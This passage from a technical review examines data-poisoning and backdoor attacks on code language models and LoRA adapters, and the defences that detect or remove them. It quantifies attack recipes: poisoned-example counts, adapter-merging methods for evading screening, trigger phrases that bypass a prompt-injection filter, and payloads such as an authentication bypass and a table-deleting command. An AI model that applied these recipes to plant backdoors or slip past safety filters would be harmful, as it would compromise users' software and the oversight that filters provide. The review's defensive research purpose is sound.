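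None of these experiments covers code. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests. They leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code, need more data. The best evidence for code comes from Aghakhani and colleagues, who kept the same 160 poisoned files and enlarged the fine-tuning set. The table lists their results alongside others. The studies measure success differently, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

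| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model, gibberish | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens | Backdoor works |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, CodeGen 350M, unsafe Flask call in docstrings | 160 | 0.2% | 80% of prompts, in ten tries |
| The same, with three times as many files | 160 | 0.067% | 80% of prompts, in ten tries |
| Wu and Sang, DeepSeek 6.7B, malicious script | about 54 | 0.3% | 4.3% of answers |
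| The same | about 180 | 1% | 57.7% of answers |
| Wu and Sang, StarCoder2-3B, malicious script | about 180 | 1% | 0% of answers |
| Tran and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, path traversal | about 9,150 | 50% of the second stage | 64.8% of completions |

Tripling the clean data made no difference to the Flask attack, which fits the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned files better than the idea that it needs a fixed share. The 160 poisoned files were ten distinct files, each included sixteen times. But a threefold range is narrow, and the pattern may not continue in larger training sets. In Souly's experiments, the trigger was a string that ordinary text almost never contains, so adding clean text could not teach the model to ignore it. Download routes do occur in clean code, mostly with the safe call, and a larger training set contains more of them. Based on how often they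 appeared in Aghakhani's sample, the set of 80,000 files held about 30 safe examples and the set of 240,000 about 90. A pre-training set with hundreds of millions of files would hold many thousands of safe examples to counteract the same 160 poisoned files. Souly's result is more likely to apply to targeted attacks, where the trigger is one company's copyright line or one developer's signature.

Wu and Sang's claim that 50 samples can contaminate a whole training environment is weakly supported. When 0.3% of the training data was poisoned, or 54 examples, the attack worked in 4.3% of cases on DeepSeek and never on the other four models. At 1%, success ranged from zero to 57.7% across the models, so the choice of model mattered as much as the amount of poisoned data. Because they kept the training set the same size throughout, their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned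 examples from the effect of their share of the data.

One result suggests that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples in the training data. When Tran and colleagues merged their two training stages into one, the poisoned examples for path traversal made up about 8% of the mixture, and the backdoor did not take hold, which they attribute to dilution. However, the tuned model's vulnerability rates were almost identical to those of the untouched model. On triggered path traversal prompts, both rates were 37.8%. Such a close match would be odd after training on more than 100,000 examples, and a fault in the run could explain it as well as dilution could.

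An attacker may also need more poisoned examples to make a backdoor last than to plant it. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. About 100 examples of the opposite behaviour, German questions with English answers, cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Commercial code generators go through several rounds of tuning after pre-training, whereas the code experiments described here added the poison in the last round of training before the test, the best time for an attacker.

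## Finding poisoned data and removing backdoors

A team that suspects its training data can filter the data before training, change how the model learns from it, search the finished model for a trigger, or check each input as it arrives. If these all fail, the team can still trace a bad suggestion back to the files that caused it. Tests of filters usually report recall, the share of poisoned examples that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. Because poison is rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate discards a lot of clean data. In a set of 10,000 files with 1% poison, a filter with 100% recall and a 10% false-positive rate removes all 100 poisoned files and 990 clean ones.

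### Poison in the model's internal signals

The oldest filters come from image recognition. The team trains a model on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and records the model's internal activations for each one. A backdoored model must treat examples that contain the trigger differently from others, and the activations may show this. The team removes the suspicious examples and trains a new model on the rest.

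Activation clustering takes all the examples with one label, such as "safe", and splits their activation vectors into two groups, keeping similar vectors together. It flags the smaller group as poison if that group falls below a set size.

The spectral signature method gives each example an outlier score instead:

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v_j\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the vector for example $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average vector, and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the directions in which the vectors vary most (the top right singular vectors of the centred data). The team removes the examples with the highest scores. The original method used only one direction. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) applied the method to code in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) credits them with showing that extra directions can improve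 detection. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi achieved high detection rates, but the models they used were simple.

They also poisoned between 5% and 20% of the training data, which the survey by Yang and colleagues calls impractical for a real attacker. The amount matters because the method can only find poison that stands out in one of the top $k$ directions. Suppose a trigger shifts an example's vector by 10 units in some direction. If 10% of examples contain the trigger, they add 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to the variance in that direction. At 1% they add only 0.99, and ordinary differences between programs can easily add more than that.

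*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on CodeBERT with 1% of the data poisoned, using five kinds of trigger. Two add a short token such as `rb` to a function or variable name, two insert a statement that never runs, and one renames an identifier. Each cell in the table gives recall, false-positive rate and running time, averaged over the five triggers. The table also includes ONION, a defence for ordinary text that flags words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent, and KillBadCode, the researchers' own filter.

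| Task | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ONION | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 27.2%, 26.2%, 37 min | 26.1%, 13.2%, 36 min | 25.1%, 69.2%, 23 h | 100%, 10.1%, 20 min |
| Clone detection | 22.8%, 34.1%, 4.5 h | 1.0%, 3.1%, 4.5 h | 26.0%, 62.8%, 17 h | 100%, 9.1%, 21 min |
| Code search | 16.8%, 26.8%, 7.7 h | 7.4%, 8.9%, 7.7 h | 43.1%, 79.5%, 43 h | 100%, 6.1%, 43 min |
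| Code repair | 55.0%, 31.1%, 25 h | 1.1%, 3.2%, 25 h | 32.0%, 73.7%, 31 h | 100%, 2.0%, 5 min |

A filter that removes files at random has equal recall and false-positive rates. Activation clustering did no better than random removal on vulnerability detection, and did worse on clone detection and code search. On code repair, it caught over 98% of the poisoned data for two of the triggers but under 33% for the other three, so a team that does not know the trigger cannot rely on it. Spectral signatures beat random removal only on vulnerability detection. Both methods are also slow, mainly because they require training a model on the poisoned data first. For code repair, this took over 24 hours.

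### Code that looks unnatural

KillBadCode detects poisoned data without needing a poisoned model. It relies on programmers writing code repetitive enough that even a crude statistical model can predict much of it. A trigger such as `rb` in the middle of a variable name makes the code harder to predict.

The filter first trains a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 clean functions. It then deletes one token at a time from each suspect function and measures whether the rest becomes easier to predict. If $H(s)$ is the 4-gram model's average surprise at code $s$, and $s_{\setminus i}$ is the same code without its $i$-th token, the score for a token $t$ is

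$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s} \sum_{i:\, s_i = t} \max\big(0,\; H(s) - H(s_{\setminus i})\big)$$

The outer sum runs over the whole dataset, which is the main difference from ONION. In a single function, deleting a harmless token such as `hex` can help more than deleting the trigger `rb`, but over thousands of functions only the gains from deleting `rb` add up. KillBadCode removes every example that contains any of the ten highest-scoring tokens.

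It caught all the poison in all 20 combinations of task and trigger. False-positive rates ranged from 0.5% to 23.4%. The abstract gives their average as 8.30%, but the detailed results average 6.8%. The rate was highest for the renamed identifier in vulnerability detection, where Sun and colleagues also report that 77.6% of the removed examples were poisoned. That cannot be right for a training set with 1% poison. Devign has 21,854 training functions, so a 23.4% false-positive rate would remove about 5,070 clean functions along with 219 poisoned ones, and only 4% of the removed examples would be poisoned.

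Losing that much clean data barely reduced CodeBERT's accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities, which fell from 61.9% to 61.7% after filtering. The attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 33.5%. This is close to the 30.8% measured for a model trained on clean data, which misclassifies many vulnerable functions as safe even without an attack, so the filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Results were similar for StarCoder-1B fine-tuned for the same task.

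Larger language models made worse filters. With CodeBERT in place of the 4-gram model, recall on one attack fell to 59.9% and the false-positive rate rose from 3.8% to 65.2%. CodeLlama flagged 92.9% of clean functions and took 21 hours. These models use the whole function as context, so they assign a higher probability to a single odd token. The filter's performance also depends on its tokenizer. Replacing CodeLlama's tokenizer with CodeBERT's cut average recall on vulnerability detection from 100% to 8.4%.

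An attacker who knows about KillBadCode can choose triggers that fit the surrounding code. In two tests of such triggers, KillBadCode's average recall was still 96.5% and 94.9%. A very common token such as `get`, which occurs in 61% of the Python functions in the code search dataset, would escape the filter, but it makes a poor trigger because the model sees it in so many clean examples. Triggers outside the code are a more serious gap. KillBadCode is not suited to triggers in comments, such as those in the docstring attacks of Aghakhani and colleagues. The formatting trigger of Tran and colleagues contains no unusual token. None of the 20 tests involved code completion, where the trigger may be the task the programmer is working on.

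### Slowing down what the model learns from poison

A team that cannot find the poisoned data may still be able to stop the model from learning the backdoor. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied models that write code from a description and models that repair code. In the poisoned examples for code generation, the description contained the meaningless tag "bb", and the answer contained a database query with an added condition that is always true. This condition lets an intruder log in without a valid password. In the poisoned examples for repair, the answer contained an infinite loop.

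Stronger generators learned the backdoor more easily. On the Lyra benchmark, with one tag in 1% of the training examples, CodeT5 produced the payload for 58.2% of triggered requests and CodeBERT for 1.2%. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, the rates were 97.0% and 18.2%. In the same study, models learned the main patterns in the data first and became sensitive to the trigger later, an effect known as early learning.

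They attribute the later stage to the standard loss function, cross-entropy. If the model gives the training answer a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$ and its slope has size $1/p$, so training pushes hardest on the examples that fit worst. A plausible answer with $p = 0.5$ has a slope of 2, while a poisoned answer that contradicts everything else the model has learned might have $p = 0.001$ and a slope of 1,000.

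Their replacement, DeCE, limits this push by blending the model's prediction with another distribution and by softening the training labels. In a simplified version that uses $0.9p + 0.1$ in place of $p$, the slope of the loss can never exceed 9, however small $p$ is. As training continues, DeCE gives more weight to the model's own predictions and less to the labels, so poisoned examples have less influence late in training.

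Yang and colleagues tested DeCE on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. It protected them better than four other defences that act during training, while preserving ordinary performance. It worked better still when combined with input filters such as ONION. DeCE adds very little computation because it changes only the loss. But it depends on clean examples setting the main pattern, and an attacker who runs the training, as in Tran and colleagues' attack, can add as much poisoned data as they like.

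### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

A team that downloads a trained model usually has no access to its training data. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents EliBadCode, which needs only the model's weights and some clean examples. The method searches for a piece of text that acts like the backdoor's trigger (trigger inversion), then retrains the model to ignore that text.

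For each possible label $y$, the search looks for the text $t$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(t, y) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(s \oplus t),\, y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $s$ is a clean function, $s \oplus t$ is the same function with $t$ inserted, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's answer is from $y$. A low value means that adding $t$ drives most functions towards label $y$. In a backdoored model, one label should be much easier to reach than the others, and that label is probably the attacker's.

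Trying every trigger is impossible because CodeBERT's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. EliBadCode first discards tokens that could not appear in a variable or function name. It starts from a random five-token trigger and uses the model's gradients to list 64 promising replacements for each token. It then tries 64 random substitutions from those lists, keeps the best, and repeats. It places each candidate trigger in names that have little influence on the model's answer. In a more influential position, almost any change might flip the answer, and the search would find an ordinary weakness instead of the backdoor. Finally, EliBadCode drops tokens that contribute nothing to the trigger.

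To remove the backdoor, EliBadCode adds the recovered trigger to a fifth of its clean examples, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes only the last layer of the model. The clean examples amount to 10% of the original training set, which someone who has just downloaded a model may struggle to obtain.

Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on 27 backdoored models, covering three attacks, three tasks and three architectures (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder). On vulnerability detection, it cut the success rate of the `rb` attack from an average of 99.8% to 2.6%. They report an accuracy loss of 0.01% in the abstract, but their detailed results show a loss of about 1.2 percentage points, which is noticeable because these models beat guessing by only 13 to 15 points on this task.

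The most resistant attack was AFRAIDOOR, which generates a different trigger for each program (*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*). The repair cut its success rate from about 96% to 10% on vulnerability detection and from about 94% to 15% on clone detection. It was only partially effective on code search, where the attacks move a chosen piece of code from around the middle of the results to the top 9–11%. After the repair, that code still appeared in the top 24–26%.

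### Backdoors that nobody planted

Trigger inversion also finds triggers in models that nobody has attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) showed this for image and text models, and Chen, Sun and colleagues showed it for code models in *Securing Code Understanding* (2026). They call these triggers natural backdoors.

EliBadCode's search was run on models trained normally on clean data, in 44 scenarios. CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder were each tested with twelve targets across vulnerability detection, code search, summarization and repair. StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B were each tested with four summarization targets, such as making the model write "close" where the summary should have "open".

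Triggers worked best against classifiers. The best trigger changed UniXcoder's prediction from "vulnerable" to "safe" for 73.8% of functions, compared with 57.2% for CodeBERT and only 9.9% for CodeT5. In summarization and repair, most success rates were below 10%, and the highest was 22.4%. The two larger models did no better than the small ones, with rates between 2.6% and 10.4%. Chen and colleagues also distilled GPT-3.5's summaries into a small model and searched that model for triggers. One of these triggers worked on GPT-3.5 12% of the time, while two others failed.

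These triggers probably work because of bias in the training data. In the code search data, for example, the token `filename` occurs unusually often in functions whose descriptions mention files, so the model learns to use it as a shortcut. Renaming one variable from `path` to `filename` moved a function containing a hard-coded password from sixth to second place in CodeBERT's results for "Read credentials from file". Every trigger examined for CodeBERT's search and summarization tasks contained at least one token with a strong bias of this kind, and removing that token weakened the trigger much more than removing any other. Changing training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, made little difference.

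Not all of these triggers are natural. The trigger that made CodeBERT classify vulnerable functions as safe was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, a name no programmer would write, and "Choice" never occurs in the training data. Chen and colleagues argue that natural backdoors differ from ordinary adversarial examples because they reflect patterns in the data. `filename` fits that description, but the CodeBERT trigger looks more like an adversarial example that works on many programs.

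Finding a trigger does not prove that someone attacked the model, because triggers can also occur naturally. Planted triggers tend to be stronger. In vulnerability detection, two planted backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time, and in CodeBERT's last layer they shifted the model's internal signals by 7.8 units on average, compared with 2.8 for natural triggers. But no established cut-off separates the two. Attacks on code generators often succeed less than 70% of the time, so a planted backdoor in a generator can be weaker than a natural one in a classifier.

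Defences built for planted backdoors worked inconsistently against natural ones. The table shows the attack success rate of natural triggers on vulnerability detection, averaged over both labels. The CodePurify defence finds and replaces suspicious tokens in an input.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
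| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

The training-data filters predictably failed, since there was no poison to find. Unlearning looks much better, but the test favoured it because the researchers measured success with triggers the search had already found. They acknowledge that a trigger the search missed could still work almost as well as before.

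ScanNBT searches for more triggers. When the search stops improving, it records the best trigger, bans that trigger's tokens and starts again. For one target in vulnerability detection, 93% of the tokens in ScanNBT's triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode, when each ran for 15 minutes. New triggers are easy to find, which suggests that a team cannot expect to remove them all.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

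A defender can also leave the model unchanged and look for inputs that contain a trigger. OSeql, from *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023), relies on the fact that a backdoored model depends heavily on the trigger. The tool removes one line of code at a time, runs the model on each shortened version, and looks for an outlier among the outputs. If a 30-line function is labeled "safe" in every version except the one without line 12, then line 12 is probably the trigger, and a person examines it.

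The check runs the model 31 times to classify a 30-line function. It suits a trigger on a single line, such as a statement that never runs. A renamed variable usually appears on several lines, so removing any one of them leaves the trigger in place. False alarms are also likely, because the line that causes a real vulnerability also strongly influences a classifier with no backdoor.

Code search needs a different check because the backdoor has two parts, a common word in the user's query and a trigger in the code, and neither has any effect alone. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks whether the output changes.

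MT4DP finds frequent words in users' queries, because an attacker needs to target a word that people search for. It makes two versions of each query, one that replaces the frequent word with a rare synonym and one that replaces it with a blank. It then re-ranks the original search results against each version. A clean model should produce a similar order, but a backdoored model should rank the malicious code lower once the target word is gone. If the order changes by more than a set amount, MT4DP reports the query as poisoned.

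Across three search models and three attacks, MT4DP's average precision was 19.5%, so about four in five alarms were false. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 27.3%, compared with 9.4% for ONION, the best of the older methods. These averages imply that MT4DP caught a little under half of the poisoned queries. Chen and colleagues' preliminary experiment helps to explain the false alarms. Replacing words with synonyms moved results by an average of 100.8 places in a poisoned model and 86.9 places in a clean one. Search models are so sensitive to wording that a backdoor adds only a little to the normal variation. MT4DP could help a team choose queries to inspect by hand, but it is too inaccurate to block results automatically.

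### Tracing a bad completion to its source

Poisoned code completion has proved especially hard to prevent. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tried the CodeQL scanner, language-model reviewers and two kinds of clustering against poisoned fine-tuning data, and found all of them ineffective. They then studied how to trace a dangerous suggestion, once a user has reported it, to the training files that caused it.

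The tool CodeTracer needs the prompt, the bad completion and the fine-tuning data, but not the model's gradients, which companies rarely keep. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, first writes a structured description of the flaw, including the unsafe behaviour, the ways someone might disguise it and the relevant lines of code. UniXcoder then turns those lines into a vector and compares it with every function in the training data. Each file gets the score of its most similar function, so an attacker can't hide a bad function by surrounding it with harmless ones. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each contains the same unsafe behaviour.

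The tests used CodeGen, fine-tuned on 80,000 clean Python files plus a small number of poisoned ones. The attacks used three flaws: unsafe web templates, web requests that skip certificate checks, and servers open to every network. Most of the eight attacks succeeded on 35% to 89% of prompts with only 20 poisoned files, or 0.025% of the data. TrojanPuzzle, which spreads each example over seven variants, used 140 files and succeeded on 17% to 23% of prompts.

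CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten other tracing methods missed far more, often over 80%. Removing the files it flagged and retraining reduced every attack's success rate to 3% or less. It also flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each test, so most flagged files were clean when only 20 were poisoned, but there were still few enough for a person to read. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33, and the tool also worked with 8 million clean files.

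Gao and colleagues also tested CodeTracer against attackers who knew how it worked. They padded malicious functions with unrelated code to disguise the functions' vectors, and inserted comments telling the language model not to analyse the code nearby. CodeTracer still found nearly all the poisoned data.

CodeTracer can't show that the poison was deliberate. The tests assumed that a backdoor had caused each bad completion and that users reported honestly. But models also pick up flaws such as the unsafe Flask call from careless programmers' public code. CodeTracer would probably identify those programmers' files too, because it looks for the flaw, not for intent. An attacker could also report an invented completion to get someone else's files removed. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports. To establish that an attack took place, the reviewer would also need to check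 where the files came from, for instance whether new accounts had published many near-copies.

### Generators, classifiers and running costs

The defences with the best detection figures have mostly been tested on classifiers or small models. The times below were measured on the researchers' own hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Tested on | Cost |
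|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Training data | Classifiers, code search, code repair | 36 minutes to 25 hours, mostly to train a first model |
| KillBadCode | Training data and 2,000 clean functions | Classifiers, code search, code repair | 5 to 43 minutes |
| DeCE | Control of training | Code generation and repair, with brief tests on classifiers | One ordinary training run |
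| EliBadCode | Weights and clean examples | Classifiers and code search | About 15 minutes per label for CodeBERT's trigger search, plus fine-tuning |
| OSeql | Access to the model and a human reviewer | Classifiers | One extra run per line of input |
| MT4DP | Access to the search model | Code search | Two extra rankings per query |
| CodeTracer | Fine-tuning data and a reported completion | Code completion | 47 seconds and $0.33 per report |

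Trigger inversion is the hardest of these to extend to generators because it needs a separate search for each target output. A vulnerability classifier has only two labels, so two searches are enough, but a generator can produce any text, so the defender would have to guess the payload before looking for its trigger. When Chen and colleagues chose the target words for summarization and repair, each search on CodeBERT took 4 to 5.5 hours, compared with 15 minutes for a classifier's label. The search also works only for triggers made of tokens. It cannot find a formatting trigger like the one in *Poison with Style*, because layout cannot vary smoothly as the gradients require.

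## Backdoors carried by fine-tuning and shared adapters

Few people will download a whole language model from an unknown publisher when a well-known company offers a similar one. People are more willing to try a stranger's adapter, because it is small and is advertised as improving a model they already trust. A LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B is about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*). In May 2025, Liu, Zhong and colleagues counted 848 shared adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone, 94% of them LoRA (*LoRATK*, 2025). Some serving software can swap adapters on a running model, so users can try several quickly.

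Making an adapter also requires little hardware. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained all the malicious adapters in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Of the 311 public adapters they examined, 89% came without fully public training data, so users could not fully check them for poisoning.

### Poisoned tuning data

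An attacker wants the adapter to do its advertised job on ordinary inputs and to produce the payload when the trigger appears. Both aims fit into one loss function:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{task}}}\big[\ell(f_{W_0+BA}(x),\, y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{bd}}}\big[\ell(f_{W_0+BA}(x\oplus t),\, y^{*})\big]$$

The first term is the task loss on clean examples, and the second is the backdoor loss, where $x \oplus t$ is an input with the trigger $t$ added and $y^{*}$ is the payload. Training updates only $A$ and $B$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backdoor loss. Mixing $k$ poisoned examples into $n$ clean ones and training as usual amounts to choosing $\lambda = k/n$. A small $\lambda$ can be enough to implant the backdoor if the clean examples never contain the trigger.

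Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this to a coding assistant. They trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B on CodeAlpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming instructions, and added poisoned examples amounting to 1% to 2% of that number. The poisoned examples trained the model to mention Amazon when a user asked about OpenAI, which it did in 85% of answers, up from none. The adapter's score on the MBPP programming problems fell only from 19.8% to 19.4%, still above the 17.4% of the model without an adapter. This backdoor inserted a brand name rather than vulnerable code. The best evidence for an adapter that writes vulnerable code when triggered is still the formatting attack by Tran and colleagues, who also used LoRA.

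*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) is the most detailed study of how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor an adapter, though it does not involve code. The adapter turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small general-purpose model, into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The clean training set has 546 examples. Each poisoned example is a real injection prefixed with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labelled benign. (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) Anyone who knows the phrase can then get past the filter. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 60 test injections that the model fails to flag when the phrase precedes them.

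Lelle trained rank-16 adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix, with three random seeds at most settings. In the table, the figure after each mean is the standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points.

| Poisoned examples | Ratio to clean examples | ASR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | ASR, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% (one run) | 25.6% ± 24.7 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.7% (one run) | 85.0% ± 9.8 |
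| 15 | 2.7% | 31.1% ± 8.6 | 96.1% ± 4.4 |
| 19 | 3.5% | 56.1% ± 5.5 | not tested |
| 20 | 3.7% | 72.8% ± 17.1 | 100% (one run) |
| 22 | 4.0% | 68.9% ± 21.7 | not tested |
| 23 | 4.2% | 91.7% ± 2.4 | not tested |
| 25 | 4.6% | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

The backdoor became reliable on the smaller model at 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2%. On the 7B model, 15 or fewer were enough. With five, the backdoor's success rate on the 7B model ranged from 3.3% to 58.3% depending on the seed, though the paper's summary gives only the 58%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between about 94% and 98% throughout, so an ordinary test of the filter would not reveal the backdoor.

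Lelle attributes the variation between seeds to the choice of examples, since some injections seem to teach the trigger better than others. This is plausible, but the same seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the training order, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three. The clean set was also always the same size, so the experiment cannot answer the question Souly and colleagues raised, whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the training data.

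With 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 52.8% at adapter rank 8 and reached 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy hardly changed. It would be risky to treat a low rank as protection, because the publisher chooses the rank and can make up for a small one with more poisoned examples.

### Triggers that spread to similar text

A backdoor often responds to more than the exact phrase in the training data. Lelle tested 42 phrases on the 1.5B adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples. Other RFC citations triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, or 90% without a section number. Citations of other standards in the same form, such as "according to CWE-89 section 3.2", triggered it only 17% of the time. The model had learned to respond mainly to "RFC" and a number, not to official-looking citations in general. With 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor generalized little beyond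 the exact phrase, which triggered it 53% of the time, compared with 26% for other RFC citations.

Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, instead learned to respond to almost anything beginning with lowercase "per" in the two adapters where the backdoor took hold. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", included as a nonsense control, let 85% to 90% of injections through, probably because the tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with "per". A longer trigger of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", generalized only to close variants. It was also less reliable, with a mean ASR of 79.4% on Qwen 1.5B at 25 poisoned examples.

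When a backdoor also responds to variations of its trigger phrase, the attacker has some freedom in wording, and accidental activation is more likely. A defender can also find the backdoor without guessing the exact phrase. But nobody can yet predict which part of a trigger a given model will learn to respond to.

### One backdoor merged into many adapters

Training a poisoned adapter for every task people might want would be slow. In LoRATK, the attacker instead trains one adapter on the backdoor alone, merges it with useful adapters that other people have published, and uploads each result as an improved version. Merging takes a few lines of arithmetic, and a standard software library has a function for it.

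The difficulty is that adapters can interfere with each other. In the simple merge from the 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, the attacker adds the matching matrices of the task adapter and the backdoor adapter:

$$(B_{\text{task}} + B_{\text{bd}})(A_{\text{task}} + A_{\text{bd}}) = B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{task}} + B_{\text{bd}}A_{\text{bd}} + B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{bd}} + B_{\text{bd}}A_{\text{task}}$$

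The first two products are the changes the adapters were trained to make. The last two are by-products that neither was trained for.

LoRATK reduces the overlap by training a backdoor adapter that changes only the feed-forward matrices, which many task adapters leave unchanged. These matrices process each token separately, while the attention matrices in each layer move information between tokens. A task adapter that changes only attention can share a file with the backdoor without any by-products. LoRATK uses the feed-forward matrices because removing that part of a backdoored adapter for Llama-3.1-8B cut the ASR from 100% to zero, while removing any one of the attention parts left it at 100%. Lelle found much the same in Qwen 1.5B by replacing some of a poisoned adapter's internal signals with those of a clean one. Doing this for one feed-forward matrix across four layers cut the ASR from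 73.3% to 3.3%, while doing it for the attention matrix tested never brought the ASR below 46.7%.

Liu and colleagues compared this recipe with others on Llama-3.1-8B, for eight commonsense question sets and MBPP. The payloads were insults, refusals to answer and compliance with harmful requests.

| How the attacker makes the adapter | Commonsense score | Commonsense ASR | MBPP score | MBPP ASR |
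|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task adapter, no attack | 87.5 | – | 43.7 | – |
| Train on task data and poison together | 87.4 | 99.7% | 16.9 | 100% |
| Tune a finished task adapter on poison | 41.3 | 99.8% | 10.6 | 99.9% |
| Merge adapters that change the same matrices | 85.9 | 55.3% | 18.6 | 96.4% |
| Merge with a feed-forward-only backdoor | 84.8 | 95.8% | 34.9 | 99.6% |

The feed-forward merge lowers the score on commonsense questions by less than three points, but it lowers the code score by a fifth. On Mistral-7B, with a different trigger, the code score fell further, from 34.3 to 19.7. Few people will use an adapter that produces noticeably worse programs, so LoRATK's claim to combine useful adapters with a backdoor is weakest for code.

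Varying the payload's wording also helped the backdoor survive a simple merge. When every poisoned answer was the same insult, the ASR after merging was only 0.6%. It rose to 27.6% after another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote the insults in varied words. The rewriting cost less than a dollar and had to be done only once.

A sharing platform could screen out these files by their unusual structure, since very few benign adapters change the feed-forward matrices and only some of the attention matrices. To avoid such screening, Liu and colleagues offer an alternative recipe that adds changes to the remaining attention matrices, taken from a second backdoor adapter, which gives the file a very common structure. On Llama, this recipe performed about as well as the feed-forward merge. On Mistral, it preserved more of the coding ability, scoring 26.3.

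### Fitting a backdoor to one published adapter

In CBA, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker publishes a backdoored near-copy of a single popular adapter. Like LoRATK's merging recipe, CBA does not need the adapter's original training data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless presents CBA as filling a gap left by LoRATK, since attackers usually lack that data. CBA differs from LoRATK in that it fits the backdoor to the adapter it will be merged with and lets the attacker adjust the backdoor's strength afterwards.

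The attacker first makes substitute training data, using a commercial language model to write sample inputs from the adapter's public description and the adapter itself to generate the answers. The attacker keeps varying the inputs and saves those that strongly activate parts of the adapter that earlier inputs did not. This yields a few hundred to a few thousand examples. The attacker then poisons up to 30% of them and trains a second adapter on the data. Because so many examples are poisoned, the second adapter's backdoor is strong but also activates when it should not.

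The last step blends this adapter with the clean one. Inside a LoRA adapter of rank $r$, the input passes through a bottleneck of $r$ numbers. CBA rescales each of these in turn and measures how much the adapter's normal output changes. It ranks them by that effect and mixes the weights belonging to each number $i$:

$$W^i = (a - b\,\text{rank}_i)\, W^i_{\text{clean}} + (1 - a + b\,\text{rank}_i)\, W^i_{\text{poisoned}}$$

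For example, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.02$, the most important number (rank 1) takes 78% of its weights from the clean adapter, and the sixteenth takes 48%. The attacker can change $a$ and $b$ to make the backdoor stronger or harder to detect without retraining.

One of the six adapters tested involves code. It turns English questions into SQL queries, and the payload is a command that deletes a table. The final version produced this command for 94.5% of triggered requests. It also did so for 25.8% of requests in which the trigger sentence was incomplete or missing, down from 64.1% before blending. That is still a high rate, because an unintended deletion command could destroy data and expose the attack. The adapter's ordinary performance fell only from 93.6% to 93.1%, but this score measures whether a query ran, not whether it answered the question.

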